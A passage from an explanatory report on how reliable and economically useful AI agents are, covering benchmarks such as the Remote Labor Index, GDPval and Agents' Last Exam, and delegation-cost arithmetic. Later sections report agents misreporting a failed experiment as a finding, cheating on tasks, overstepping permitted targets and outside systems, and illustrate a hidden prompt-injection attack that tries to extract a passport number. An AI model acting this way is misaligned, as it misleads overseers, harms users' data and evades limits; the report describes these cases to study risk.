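C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. If an agent succeeds in five of six attempts at a task, 10 of the 15 possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 67%. The benchmark's score is the average of pass^k over all its tasks.

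The laundry's two agents each settled 80% of disputes correctly. The one that always failed on the same cases would have a pass^5 of 80%, while the other would have a pass^5 of 0.8⁵, or 33%, if its failures fell at random.

Repeated attempts can also make an agent more useful if something can pick out the good ones. An agent that succeeds half the time will succeed in all of five attempts only 3% of the time, but in at least one of them 97% of the time. This helps a programmer with a complete set of tests, who can run all five and keep one that passes, but not a hotel guest disputing a bill, who gets one answer and can't tell whether it is a good one.

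Long tasks and repeated tasks are difficult in different but related ways. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data which found that requiring four successes out of four shortens the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.4. If the chance of failure per unit of time were constant, the factor would be four. A factor of 2.4 would reduce GPT-5's 50% horizon from 3 hours 34 minutes to about an hour and a half.

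The best current models are still inconsistent on some office work. One benchmark, AA-AnalystAgent, asks questions about real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI's figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. Its accuracy on a single attempt could be between 62.5%, if it always failed on the other questions, and 92.5%, if it got each of them right four times out of five. As with the laundry's agents, a model that always failed on the same questions would need far less checking than one that failed on them occasionally.

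For much of what an unattended worker would do, completing short tasks consistently matters more than being able to complete long ones. A year of 10,000 travel bookings is 10,000 short tasks, and one wrong booking does not affect the next, so pⁿ is not a useful measure of the year's work. The firm pays for each mistake separately. But a mistake can carry over if it gets into the agent's notes. If the agent records in March that a hotel's rates include breakfast when they do not, it may repeat the error on every later booking there. Running each booking five times will not reveal the error, because every attempt starts from the same notes.

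## Whether agents can finish paid work

Researchers set most of the tasks in the tests described so far, and a program usually marks the results. In paid work, a client or an employer decides whether the result is good enough. Three recent tests come closer to that standard by using freelance projects, the daily work of a research organisation, and past jobs done by specialists in 55 fields.

### 240 freelance projects

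Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers on the website Upwork, had already completed. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, made the index. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 work categories, including animation, architecture, product design, audio and data analysis. Each project has a written brief, the files the job requires, and the finished work the professional delivered.

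The professionals reported how long each job took and what it cost. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because some projects took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000. The projects total over 6,000 hours of work worth about $144,000.

An agent receives the brief and the files, and trained evaluators compare what it produces with the professional's work. They give it one of three marks:

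1. A reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work does, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It also exceeds the professional's work in overall quality.

Three evaluators judge each project and the majority decides. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, they agree in 94.4% of cases. The main result is the automation rate:

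automation rate = projects marked 2 or 3 / all projects

Mazeika and colleagues first tried evaluating the work with detailed checklists, but these often missed what mattered. A design can satisfy every item and still look amateurish, so the evaluators judge the work as a whole.

An automation rate of 100% would probably exceed human performance. Freelancers chose which past jobs to sell to the researchers and presumably picked ones that had gone well, so a second professional given the same brief might fail to match some of them.

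The rate also counts every project equally, whatever it is worth. Half of the projects cost $200 or less, so the cheaper half are worth at most 120 × $200 = $24,000. An agent that completed only those would have an automation rate of 50% but earn no more than 17% of the money. The researchers therefore have a second measure, which they call autoflation. It is the fall in the cost of getting all the projects done if each client uses whichever is cheaper, the professional or an agent that succeeds:

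autoflation = 1 − Σ min(H, A) / Σ H

H is the professional's price for a project, and A is the cost of the cheapest agent that completes it. If no agent completes it, A is infinite. Suppose an agent completes a $200 project for $50 but fails at a $1,000 project. The total bill falls from $1,200 to $1,050, so autoflation is 12.5%, although the automation rate is 50%. Even this overstates the savings, because it leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of detecting them.

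### From six projects to 99

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, a commercial product called Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, or six of 240. The table shows how scores have changed since then. The last column is the automation rate multiplied by 240.

| Results published | Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
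| By July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Some reports give Fable 5's score as 16.1% instead of the 15.8% now on both organisations' websites, a difference too small to matter. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had judged only 218 of the model's 240 projects when the US government restricted access to it. A score of 16.1% corresponds to 35 successes out of 218. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22 projects, its score would have been 14.6%. The 15.8% would fit 38 successes out of 240, so the evaluators may have judged the missing projects later.

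According to *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), the November scores come from comparisons that Anthropic published with Fable 5.2. The best score had risen more than sixteenfold in just over a year, or about one doubling every three months. Hinchcliffe, an industry analyst, warns against extending that trend. One more doubling would take the score to 83%, and another would take it past 100%. He also points out that the 41.3% score is a share of these projects, not of jobs.

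Even so, this result is the strongest evidence so far that agents will be broadly useful before AI reaches human-level intelligence. The projects are varied, people judge them, and no programmer prepared a workflow for any of them. Sceptics could reply that Fable 5.2 is hardly a limited system, since Mollick considers it almost an AGI, though with large gaps.

### A bigger budget, a desktop and a critic

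The test set-up changed along with the models. In the first tests, agents could spend at most $30 on each project and worked either from a command line or by operating a desktop with mouse and keyboard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a much better set-up for the three models tested in July.

It ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, and added screen control to both. Each agent had a full Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, such as Blender for 3D modelling and Audacity for sound. An agent could work for up to 24 hours and use a powerful graphics processor if the job required one. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more.

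The Center also added a worker-critic loop, because agents tend to overrate their own work. After the worker agent finishes, a separate critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the result with the brief as a demanding client would. The worker then revises the project until the critic approves it or the budget runs out. The Center found that the loop improved results and helped agents use larger budgets to produce better work.

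The published comparison is between new models in this set-up and older models in weaker set-ups, so it cannot show how much of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from the models. The July results suggest that the model matters a good deal. Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same harness, although its larger budget may have helped. Hinchcliffe does not give the budget for the November scores, which makes the latest jump harder to interpret.

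The July budgets were also large for the work. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each of 240 projects, or $36,000 in total, and it completed 38 of them. At that limit, each success would have cost about $950, while the average project cost $633. Its actual spending was probably well below the limit, because the Center chose caps that agents would not often reach.

### A singer's voice and an engagement ring

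Even the weaker agents of 2025 did well at some audio work, including vocal separation, which means extracting the singer's voice from a client's recording of a song. Scale Labs lists this among the agents' early successes, along with sound effects, logos, advertising images and written reports. Good software for separating voices already exists, so the agent mainly has to choose a program, run it and return the right file. This is close to the original idea of an agent that extends narrow systems. The client can check the result by listening.

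In one project that Fable 5 failed, the client wanted a copy of an existing engagement ring with its rectangular stone replaced by a marquise cut, a long oval with pointed ends. The job required a 3D model and realistic pictures in rose and yellow gold, and the files included a photograph and a table of specifications. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier models' attempts, but on closer inspection the prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, were crude and rounded. The Center concluded that a client would not accept the ring.

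The failures at the index's launch were often more basic. Scale Labs sorted them into four groups, and some projects belong to more than one:

| Problem | Share of failed projects |
|---|---|
| Poor quality, such as childlike drawings | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work, such as a video that stops early | 35.7% |
| Corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies, such as a house that changes between views | 14.8% |

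A harness can help a lot with missing and corrupt files, since a critic or even a simple program can find them. Poor quality is harder to fix because the agent must first recognize what is wrong. By July the typical failure seems to have moved towards poor quality. The ring and Fable 5's advertisement for a tree-care company were both complete, and the advertisement matched the client's recorded voiceover fairly smoothly, but neither was good enough to use.

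### Long projects are no harder

The Center for AI Safety found that each model's success rate stayed level or rose slightly as projects took people longer, so it decided not to calculate time horizons from the projects. Under the constant failure rate that Ord first proposed, by contrast, an agent that completed 15.8% of projects of a given length would complete only about 2.5% (0.158²) of projects twice as long.

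Its explanation is that how long a task takes a person often doesn't match how hard it is for an agent. A skilled musician can quickly write down the notes of a short recording, but agents still cannot do this reliably. Digital art and programming tasks can take a person hours, but agents sometimes finish them in minutes. With only 15 to 38 successes per model, the data may be too rough to show a gentle decline, but a decline as steep as the constant-rate formula predicts would have been easy to see.

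This is good news for people who want to delegate large projects, and it weakens the argument from accumulating errors. But it also makes agents harder to manage. A manager who gives a new employee short jobs before long ones is using length as a rough guide to difficulty. This would work badly with an agent, which might fail a short job and complete a long one.

### A judge that was too easily impressed

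Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center tried to replace it with an AI agent. The agent opened both the professional's and the AI's work in real applications and decided whether a client would accept it. The Center set its pass mark so that it agreed with people about the overall success rate of four earlier systems, which was 3.3%. It then used the same pass mark on two newer models:

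| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The judge ranked the models nearly correctly, so it could still help developers track progress, but it greatly overrated the new models. OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with GDPval, its test of office work. GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other.

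A bathroom redesign project shows how a judge can go wrong. The client supplied a scanned plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. To discover this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect its geometry, and operating such programs is one of the things agents do worst.

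The critic in the worker-critic loop probably has the same weakness, since it can request corrections only for errors it detects. A busy client who looked only at the picture could make the same mistake. If developers used such a judge to train agents, the training would reward fake work that looks good. The evidence covers only two models, but it suggests that mistakes get harder to see as the work improves, so checking agents' work may not get easier as they become more capable.

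Outsiders have limited means of checking the index. Its makers keep 230 of the 240 projects private so that developers cannot train on them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, grades the benchmark "Not enough info" in its review, *Remote Labor Index*.

### Work for one employer

Epoch AI has also tested whether agents could do its own staff's jobs (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no help from people.

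The staff marked the results against a rubric listing the qualities they would expect from a colleague's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. In October 2026 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that all of this work would have been sent back for revision or rejected if a person had submitted it, so meeting two-thirds of the items doesn't mean a model can do two-thirds of an employee's job. The items a model meets may also be the easy ones. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that somebody could run.

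In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. A colleague who read only the conclusion would have learned something false, and fixing it would have meant rerunning the experiment. In a graphic design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow but put too much information in its chart to get the point across, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one.

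The formula pⁿ applies to a rubric as well as to a long job. If a rubric has 20 items, a supervisor insists on all of them, and an agent meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that a piece of work passes is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The agent would average 95% on the rubric, but the supervisor would still return nearly two-thirds of its work. Raising the success rate on each item from 95% to 99% would increase the share of acceptable work from 36% to 82%, so agents could become useful to Epoch rather suddenly after seeming nearly good enough for a long time.

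The test originally included making a basic chart, but Hong and colleagues removed that task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates the task in its daily work. Hong and colleagues expect automation to continue this way, with one task after another passing the 100% mark. The 65% average therefore covers only work that agents have not yet mastered, and it understates how much of the staff's work they can do.

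In November Epoch tried again with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard for an employee.

Fable 5.2, which completed 41.3% of the freelance projects, was one of them. The two results are compatible because a freelance client judges one finished product, whereas an employer wants someone whose work is good enough across a range of duties. Epoch's staff also know exactly how their own charts and studies should look, and much of that knowledge is hard to put in a brief. Patel had the same complaint about his podcast. Eleven tasks at one small research organisation are weak evidence about offices in general, and an employer with less exacting standards might be satisfied sooner.

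### Specialists' work in 55 fields

In June 2026 a group led by the University of California, Berkeley, released a much larger test, *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026). The group worked with more than 250 specialists to assemble 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, including finance, engineering, medicine and film effects. They chose the fields from the US government's classification of occupations and left out those whose main work is not digital.

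The specialists supplied projects that had taken them days or weeks to finish. Sun and colleagues looked for whole pieces of work with results that a program could check. Applying a colour filter to a video was too small a task. Moving a running cheetah from one video into footage of a race was suitable, because the agent has to track the animal, cut it out frame by frame, and match the colours of the two scenes. Reproducing an existing game was also suitable, because a program can compare the map and characters with the original, but designing a game with monsters was not, because it has no correct answer.

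Each task starts on a virtual machine with the specialist's software and files. The agent can use the screen, the command line or both, and it must save its work in a particular folder. A program then compares the work with a hidden reference solution. The pass rate is the share of tasks the agent completes in full, and a separate score counts partial success.

At launch, the average pass rate on the hardest of the three tiers was below 1%, and many agents completed none of its tasks. The best combination of model and agent software, GPT-5.5 in Codex, passed fewer than half of the tasks in the easiest tier and fewer than 10% in the hardest, although it had scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a well-known test of command-line work.

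Scores on the hardest tier have since risen slightly. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard, which covers the first public set of tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 15.8%. The percentages are consistent with a tier of 38 tasks, of which Opus 5.5 completed six, GPT-6 Sol five and GPT-6 Astra four. These differences are too small to rank the leaders reliably. Of the 45 combinations of model and harness listed, 21 completed no tasks, and most of those used older models.

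On the leaderboard's full public set of 147 tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 38.2% at an estimated cost of $1,340, or about $9 per task. GPT-6 Luna passed 25% for $21, or about 14 cents per task. A firm that could tell in advance which tasks suited Luna would save a great deal, but the successes and failures do not follow any rule that a manager could easily apply.

A second public set of 122 tasks replaced the first in the autumn. By late November the leaders were GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5%, Fable 5.2 at 46.9% and the Chinese model Qwen 4 at 46.7%. The new set seems somewhat easier, since Opus 5.5 scored 38.2% on the first set and 43.4% on the second. These rates also combine all tiers. The best agents now seem to complete nearly half of a varied collection of specialist tasks, but still only a small share of the hardest.

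The gap between full and partial success remains large. In Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon earned 77.4% of the available credit but completed only 45.9% of the tasks. As in Epoch's results, agents often do most of the work but leave a fault that makes it unusable as it stands. The scores do not distinguish faults that a specialist could correct in two minutes from those that would require starting again.

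Agents also do poorly on office work that relies less on vision than pictures and 3D models do. Snorkel's page lists the best scores on several such tests. On MBABench 2.0, which asks for financial models in spreadsheets, the best agent passed 15.8% of 101 tasks. On a test of insurance decisions based on incomplete and scattered evidence, the best passed 30.5%.

### Clients, colleagues and months on the job

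The Remote Labor Index and two similar tests leave out much of the work people are paid to do. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed all three. They expect AI systems with higher scores to be more useful in practice, but note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even very high scores would not mean that AI could take over whole professions.

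Clients often change their minds, sometimes after seeing the finished work, but agents in the Remote Labor Index deliver their work without hearing from the client. The index also excludes jobs that need direct contact with clients, such as tutoring and customer service. The lack of feedback could make agents look worse than they are, because one remark from a client might have been enough to get a flaw fixed. The test could also make them look better than they are, because professionals who had already finished the work supplied the briefs and files, and the researchers checked that these were complete. In an ordinary job, a freelancer may have to spend the first hour finding out what the client wants.

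The tests also leave out **colleagues**. The models Epoch tested could read background documents as a new employee would, but they could not ask a coworker why last year's chart used a different scale. They also did not have to persuade anyone, settle a disagreement or notice that two departments were working on the same problem. An agent that can finish a project alone might do all of these things badly, and these tests would not show it.

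All three tests exclude **physical work** by design. The index leaves out local photography, and Agents' Last Exam covers only work that people do mainly on computers, which rules out a nurse's shift or the laundry's deliveries even if an agent could do the paperwork well. The index also excludes some digital work that agents are probably good at, such as back-end software, the part of a program that users do not see, because its website for evaluators cannot easily display it. A freelance programmer might therefore find agents more useful than the automation rate suggests.

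Of the work the index leaves out, **duties that last for months** matter most to the idea of an agent as an employee. The index excludes search engine optimisation, which means getting a website to appear higher in search results, because a client has to wait to see whether it worked. Each project also starts afresh, so an agent gains nothing from having done the one before. Newer tests are beginning to fill this gap. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes one called ClawMark, in which jobs last several simulated days and the e-mails, calendars or other services can change while the agent is working. The exam itself is a series of connected professional assignments, where experience from one can help with the next. This is much closer to what Karpathy wanted from an intern.

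## When an agent that must be checked is worth using

Claude Fable 5.2 fails at more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, but it can still be worth trying on such a project if a bad result is easy to recognise and little is lost by discarding it. Even an agent that succeeds nine times in ten may not be worth using if finding its failures takes nearly as long as doing the work.

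### The cost of handing over a task

Someone who hands a task to an agent has to explain it, pay for the run and check the result. If the check finds a failure, the person does the task by hand after all. If the check misses one, somebody bears the damage. Handing over the task is worthwhile when

E + A + V + (1 − p)dH + (1 − p)(1 − d)L < H

H is the cost of doing the task oneself, E the cost of explaining it, A the cost of running the agent and V the cost of checking its work. The agent succeeds with probability p, the check catches a share d of its failures, and L is the average loss from a failure the check misses.

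Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time at each of two tasks that would take a professional four hours at £100 an hour. One is repairing a program that has good tests. Running the tests and reading the change takes 12 minutes and catches 95% of failures, and a missed bug costs £1,000. The other is writing a legal memo on whether a client can leave a contract. A lawyer needs two hours to look up the cited cases and reread the contract, and still misses one bad memo in five. A client who follows bad advice loses £10,000.

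| Cost | Program repair | Legal memo |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the task | £25 | £25 |
| Running the agent | £5 | £5 |
| Checking the result | £20 | £200 |
| Redoing the failures found | £76 | £64 |
| Failures that slip through | £10 | £400 |
| Total with the agent | £136 | £694 |
| Doing it oneself | £400 | £400 |

The agent cuts the cost of the repair by about two-thirds but makes the memo much more expensive. Sending the memo out unchecked would cost even more, at £2,030. With these costs, the agent would be worth using for the repair even if it succeeded only 19% of the time, but for the memo it would have to succeed about 93% of the time.

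Lawyers make mistakes too. If a lawyer working alone gave equally costly bad advice in 2% of memos, a memo written by hand would cost £600 once those mistakes were counted. The cost with the agent would also rise, to £726, because the lawyer would still write some of the memos. The agent would therefore remain the worse choice.

By this rule, an agent is more likely to be worth using for repeated work, since a firm can spread the effort of explaining a job over thousands of cases. A traveller who goes to Boston once in ten years has to explain everything for a single booking.

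### Trying the model first

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) estimated several of these costs for office work. Researchers at OpenAI chose 44 occupations that people do mostly on computers, from nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an audio technician has to draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band, showing where every microphone and loudspeaker goes.

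For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked a model's work against a professional's without being told which was which. They could sometimes guess, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The experts rated work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model, at least as good as the professional's on 47.6% of the tasks.

The professionals took 404 minutes per task on average, and an expert took 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 needed only about four and a half minutes, so it was 90 times as fast as a person. But suppose the expert tries the model once, reviews the result and does the task by hand if the result is not good enough. With M for the model's time, R for the review and w for the model's win rate, the expected time is

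M + R + (1 − w)H

GPT-5's win rate was 39%, which gives 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, so the expert works 1.12 times as fast with GPT-5 as without it. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, would slow the expert down, because a model must win more than about 28% of the time to make the expert faster. Even a model that never failed would make the expert only 3.6 times as fast if the review still took 109 minutes.

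Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 improves speed by a factor of 1.39 and cost by a factor of 1.63 if the expert keeps requesting new attempts until one is good enough. This assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. METR's repeated runs suggest that agents tend to fail the same tasks again, so on some tasks the expert would keep requesting attempts without getting a good one. But a person would probably improve the instructions between attempts.

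The estimate omits the work of explaining the task, because the models received full instructions. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. The estimate is also too strict, because it counts any work that lost to the professional's as a failure. Other experts most often rated GPT-5's losing work as acceptable but weaker.

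About 3% of the failures, or just under 2% of all tasks, were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. The researchers acknowledge that they left out the cost of such mistakes. Trying GPT-5 once saves about $55 on an average task, which would cost $361 by hand. If reviewers missed every catastrophic result, an average loss of $3,000 from each would cancel the saving.

Scores have since risen a great deal. Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, discusses a score of 70.9% from December, when GPT-5.2 was new. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for that model, counting ties, and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. If a tie is good enough to use and the other times have not changed, 84.9% would make an expert about 2.3 times as fast.

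OpenAI now also uses GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer projects. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* still uses the original tasks but compares models with one another and gives them ratings like those of chess players. Claude Opus 5.5 led in late November with 1866, against 1830 for Fable 5.2. On the usual scale, Opus would win about 55% of their comparisons. These ratings don't help with the delegation rule because no person takes part in the comparisons.

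In *GDPx*, Max Kan, Andrew Megalaa and Dylan Patel (2026) call GDPval "woefully inadequate" for today's models because its designers wrote the tasks before agents were widely used. The best model scores 12% on their own benchmark, and nearly every model scores zero in finance and law. Kan, Megalaa and Patel looked for tasks that leading models mostly fail, so these figures are not success rates for ordinary office work.

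### Work that checks itself

The repair in the example is easy to delegate because tests make checking quick and catch most failures, and programmers can usually undo the rest. Agents spread first in programming partly for these reasons.

Machine-checked mathematics goes further. An internal version of GPT-5.5 found a new proof about Ramsey numbers, which describe how large a network must be before some kind of order is certain to appear in it. Lean later verified the proof. A mathematician who uses Lean still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should, but does not have to follow every step of the argument. When checking costs almost nothing and misses almost nothing, the delegation rule shrinks to

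E + A < pH

An unreliable agent can be very useful. For example, if a proof would take £100,000 worth of a mathematician's time, it is worth spending up to £1,000 on an agent that has only a 1% chance of finding it.

A quick check is much less useful if an agent can pass it without doing the work. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of its tasks. The model's 50% time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted these attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers neither figure a robust measure of what the model can do. A firm that relied only on the automatic score would have accepted the cheating attempts as completed work.

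Legal work has no equivalent of Lean. In the Harvey legal benchmark, which Artificial Analysis runs on 120 private tasks, work with a material fabrication earns no credit even if it meets every other requirement. This standard makes sense for a memo, because one invented case can undermine the whole argument. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra passes more than twice as often as Fable 5.2. But if a lawyer still has to look up every citation in case one is invented, checking a memo takes just as long even when fewer memos are bad.

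An automated reviewer could save some of the time people spend checking an agent's work, though one that the Center for AI Safety tried on freelance work accepted far too much of it. A faster check that misses more failures may not save time overall.

### Whether to act, ask or do nothing

An agent that has accepted a task faces smaller decisions of the same kind. It can act, ask the user first or do nothing. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed that software choose the option with the highest expected value for the user.

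His example was LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook mail and calendar program. LookOut read each e-mail the user opened and estimated the probability p that the user wanted to schedule something. It had learned to do so from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. The expected value of each option is

p × (value if the user wants help) + (1 − p) × (value if the user does not)

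Suppose the values are as follows, on a scale where 1 is best:

| Option | User wants a meeting | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Create the appointment | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |

Creating the appointment is then worth p, asking is worth 0.8, and doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.8p. LookOut should do nothing when p is below 25%, ask when it is between 25% and 80%, and act when it is above 80%. Maes's mail agent also had two thresholds, which its users set by what felt right. Horvitz showed how to derive the thresholds from how bad each mistake would be, although LookOut's users could also set them directly.

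The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted window is more of a nuisance to someone concentrating on other work, so the threshold for opening one should be higher. It should be lower for a user in a hurry, who loses more when the assistant doesn't help. LookOut could also do less when it was uncertain. If it could not identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user.

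Now suppose the action is paying for a non-refundable hotel room, and a mistaken payment is worth −3 instead of 0. Acting is then worth p − 3(1 − p), which is better than asking only when p is above 95%.

Horvitz's rule works only if the probabilities are accurate, and Reid and colleagues note that language models often misstate their confidence. An agent that is 95% confident about the room but right only 80% of the time in such cases would average a value of 0.2 from paying and 0.8 from asking.

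Current agents follow something like this rule. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model fills in routine gaps and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, it can work on other parts of the job while it waits. If no answer comes, it makes reasonable assumptions about small matters but holds off on decisions with serious consequences.

### Permission to act

An agent with a payment card or a company password can do damage directly, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does no harm until somebody follows it. Some of the ways an agent can do damage have little to do with how often it succeeds at ordinary tasks.

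An agent can be misled by text it reads while working. For example, the traveller's agent might open a hotel's web page that includes an instruction to confirm the booking by sending the guest's passport number to a certain address, written in white on a white background so that a person wouldn't notice it. The agent receives the page in the same context window as the traveller's request, and it may treat the hidden instruction as part of its job. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Developers train models to give such text less weight than the user's own instructions, which makes an agent less likely to obey it but does not rule that out.

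Average success rates are misleading here because an attacker can keep trying. A trick that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in a hundred attempts. The traveller can prevent this theft by keeping the passport number from the agent, or by letting it send information only to approved addresses. Both limits make the agent less useful, since an airline will want the passport number and nobody can approve every hotel in advance.

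**Irreversible actions** are dangerous even without an attacker. An agent may delete the wrong photographs or send a confidential file to the wrong client. A person's approval is most useful before such actions, but someone who has to approve 200 requests a day may stop reading them, and then approving them takes time but prevents few mistakes.

**Overreach** means going beyond what the user has authorised in order to finish a task. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered real outside systems during tests. A blocked agent may treat a limit that somebody set on purpose as one more problem to solve, like an error message. Training that rewards only the final result can encourage this, and the persistence that helps an agent with long jobs then makes it more dangerous.

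### Whether more intelligence removes the risks

A more intelligent agent should be better at recognising a fraudulent instruction, foreseeing that an action cannot be undone and understanding what its user would object to. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra support this. After an incident involving the Hugging Face website, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible cybersecurity task goes beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

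Another of OpenAI's tests consists of computer tasks that its researchers deliberately chose to provoke unwanted behaviour. Lower scores are better:

| Model | On its own | With automatic review of its actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

The newer model was much safer, but the older one also became much safer once a separate system could reject its actions. Better software around a model can therefore make up for much of its lack of caution, at least on tasks its developer has thought to test. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra specifically to stay within its limits, so greater intelligence alone doesn't explain its improved safety.

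Later evidence is more mixed. The blog thezvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very intelligent but very unwise. It solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, does more than it was asked to, or produces what an AI grader would reward. But it scored 37.6% on the alignment part of GDPx, four times the previous best, largely because it asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data in healthcare and insurance tasks. Some users have another model supervise it to work around its faults.

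As models improve, their remaining failures also become harder to notice. On AA-Briefcase, a test whose projects involve thousands of scattered files and would take people weeks, weaker models miss relevant documents or produce unusable work. Stronger models "fail more quietly" (The Decoder, *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, 2026). They meet the obvious requirements but miss details that a reader would notice only by comparing several sources. The best model in June, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks.

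In the legal example, suppose a better model writes good memos 90% of the time instead of 80%, but its mistakes are subtler and the lawyer catches only 60% of them instead of 80%. The firm then spends less on rewriting memos, but the share of all memos that are bad and reach clients is 0.1 × 0.4, or 4%, the same as before.

Each failure can also do more damage. GPT-6 Astra found and used two previously unknown software vulnerabilities during a security evaluation, so it could do more harm than a weaker model if it went beyond its instructions. OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. According to an international scientific assessment cited by Reid and colleagues, agents' failures are distinctive because people have fewer opportunities to intervene. There will be even fewer opportunities if owners respond to better performance by giving agents more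 permissions and checking them less.

More intelligence can thus make failures rarer without making an agent safe to leave unsupervised. Limits on permissions work however intelligent the agent is. The laundry's rule that a manager must approve any credit over £500 caps the loss from a single credit, whether the agent has misread a delivery note or obeyed a thief's hidden instruction. The laundry would also need a daily limit, because a hundred unauthorised credits of £499 would cost it £49,900.

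## What firms and workers have gained from agents so far

Firms have used agents long enough for researchers to look for the benefits directly, instead of estimating them from test scores. The most careful evidence is about programming, where people use agents most. For other kinds of work, much of the evidence comes from surveys of executives, and most of the organisations behind those surveys sell AI services.

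### Programmers who thought they were faster

METR's first trial, in early 2025, found that AI made experienced programmers slower (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The trial included 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

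The researchers measured the change in the average time per job:

S = (time with AI allowed / time with AI forbidden) − 1

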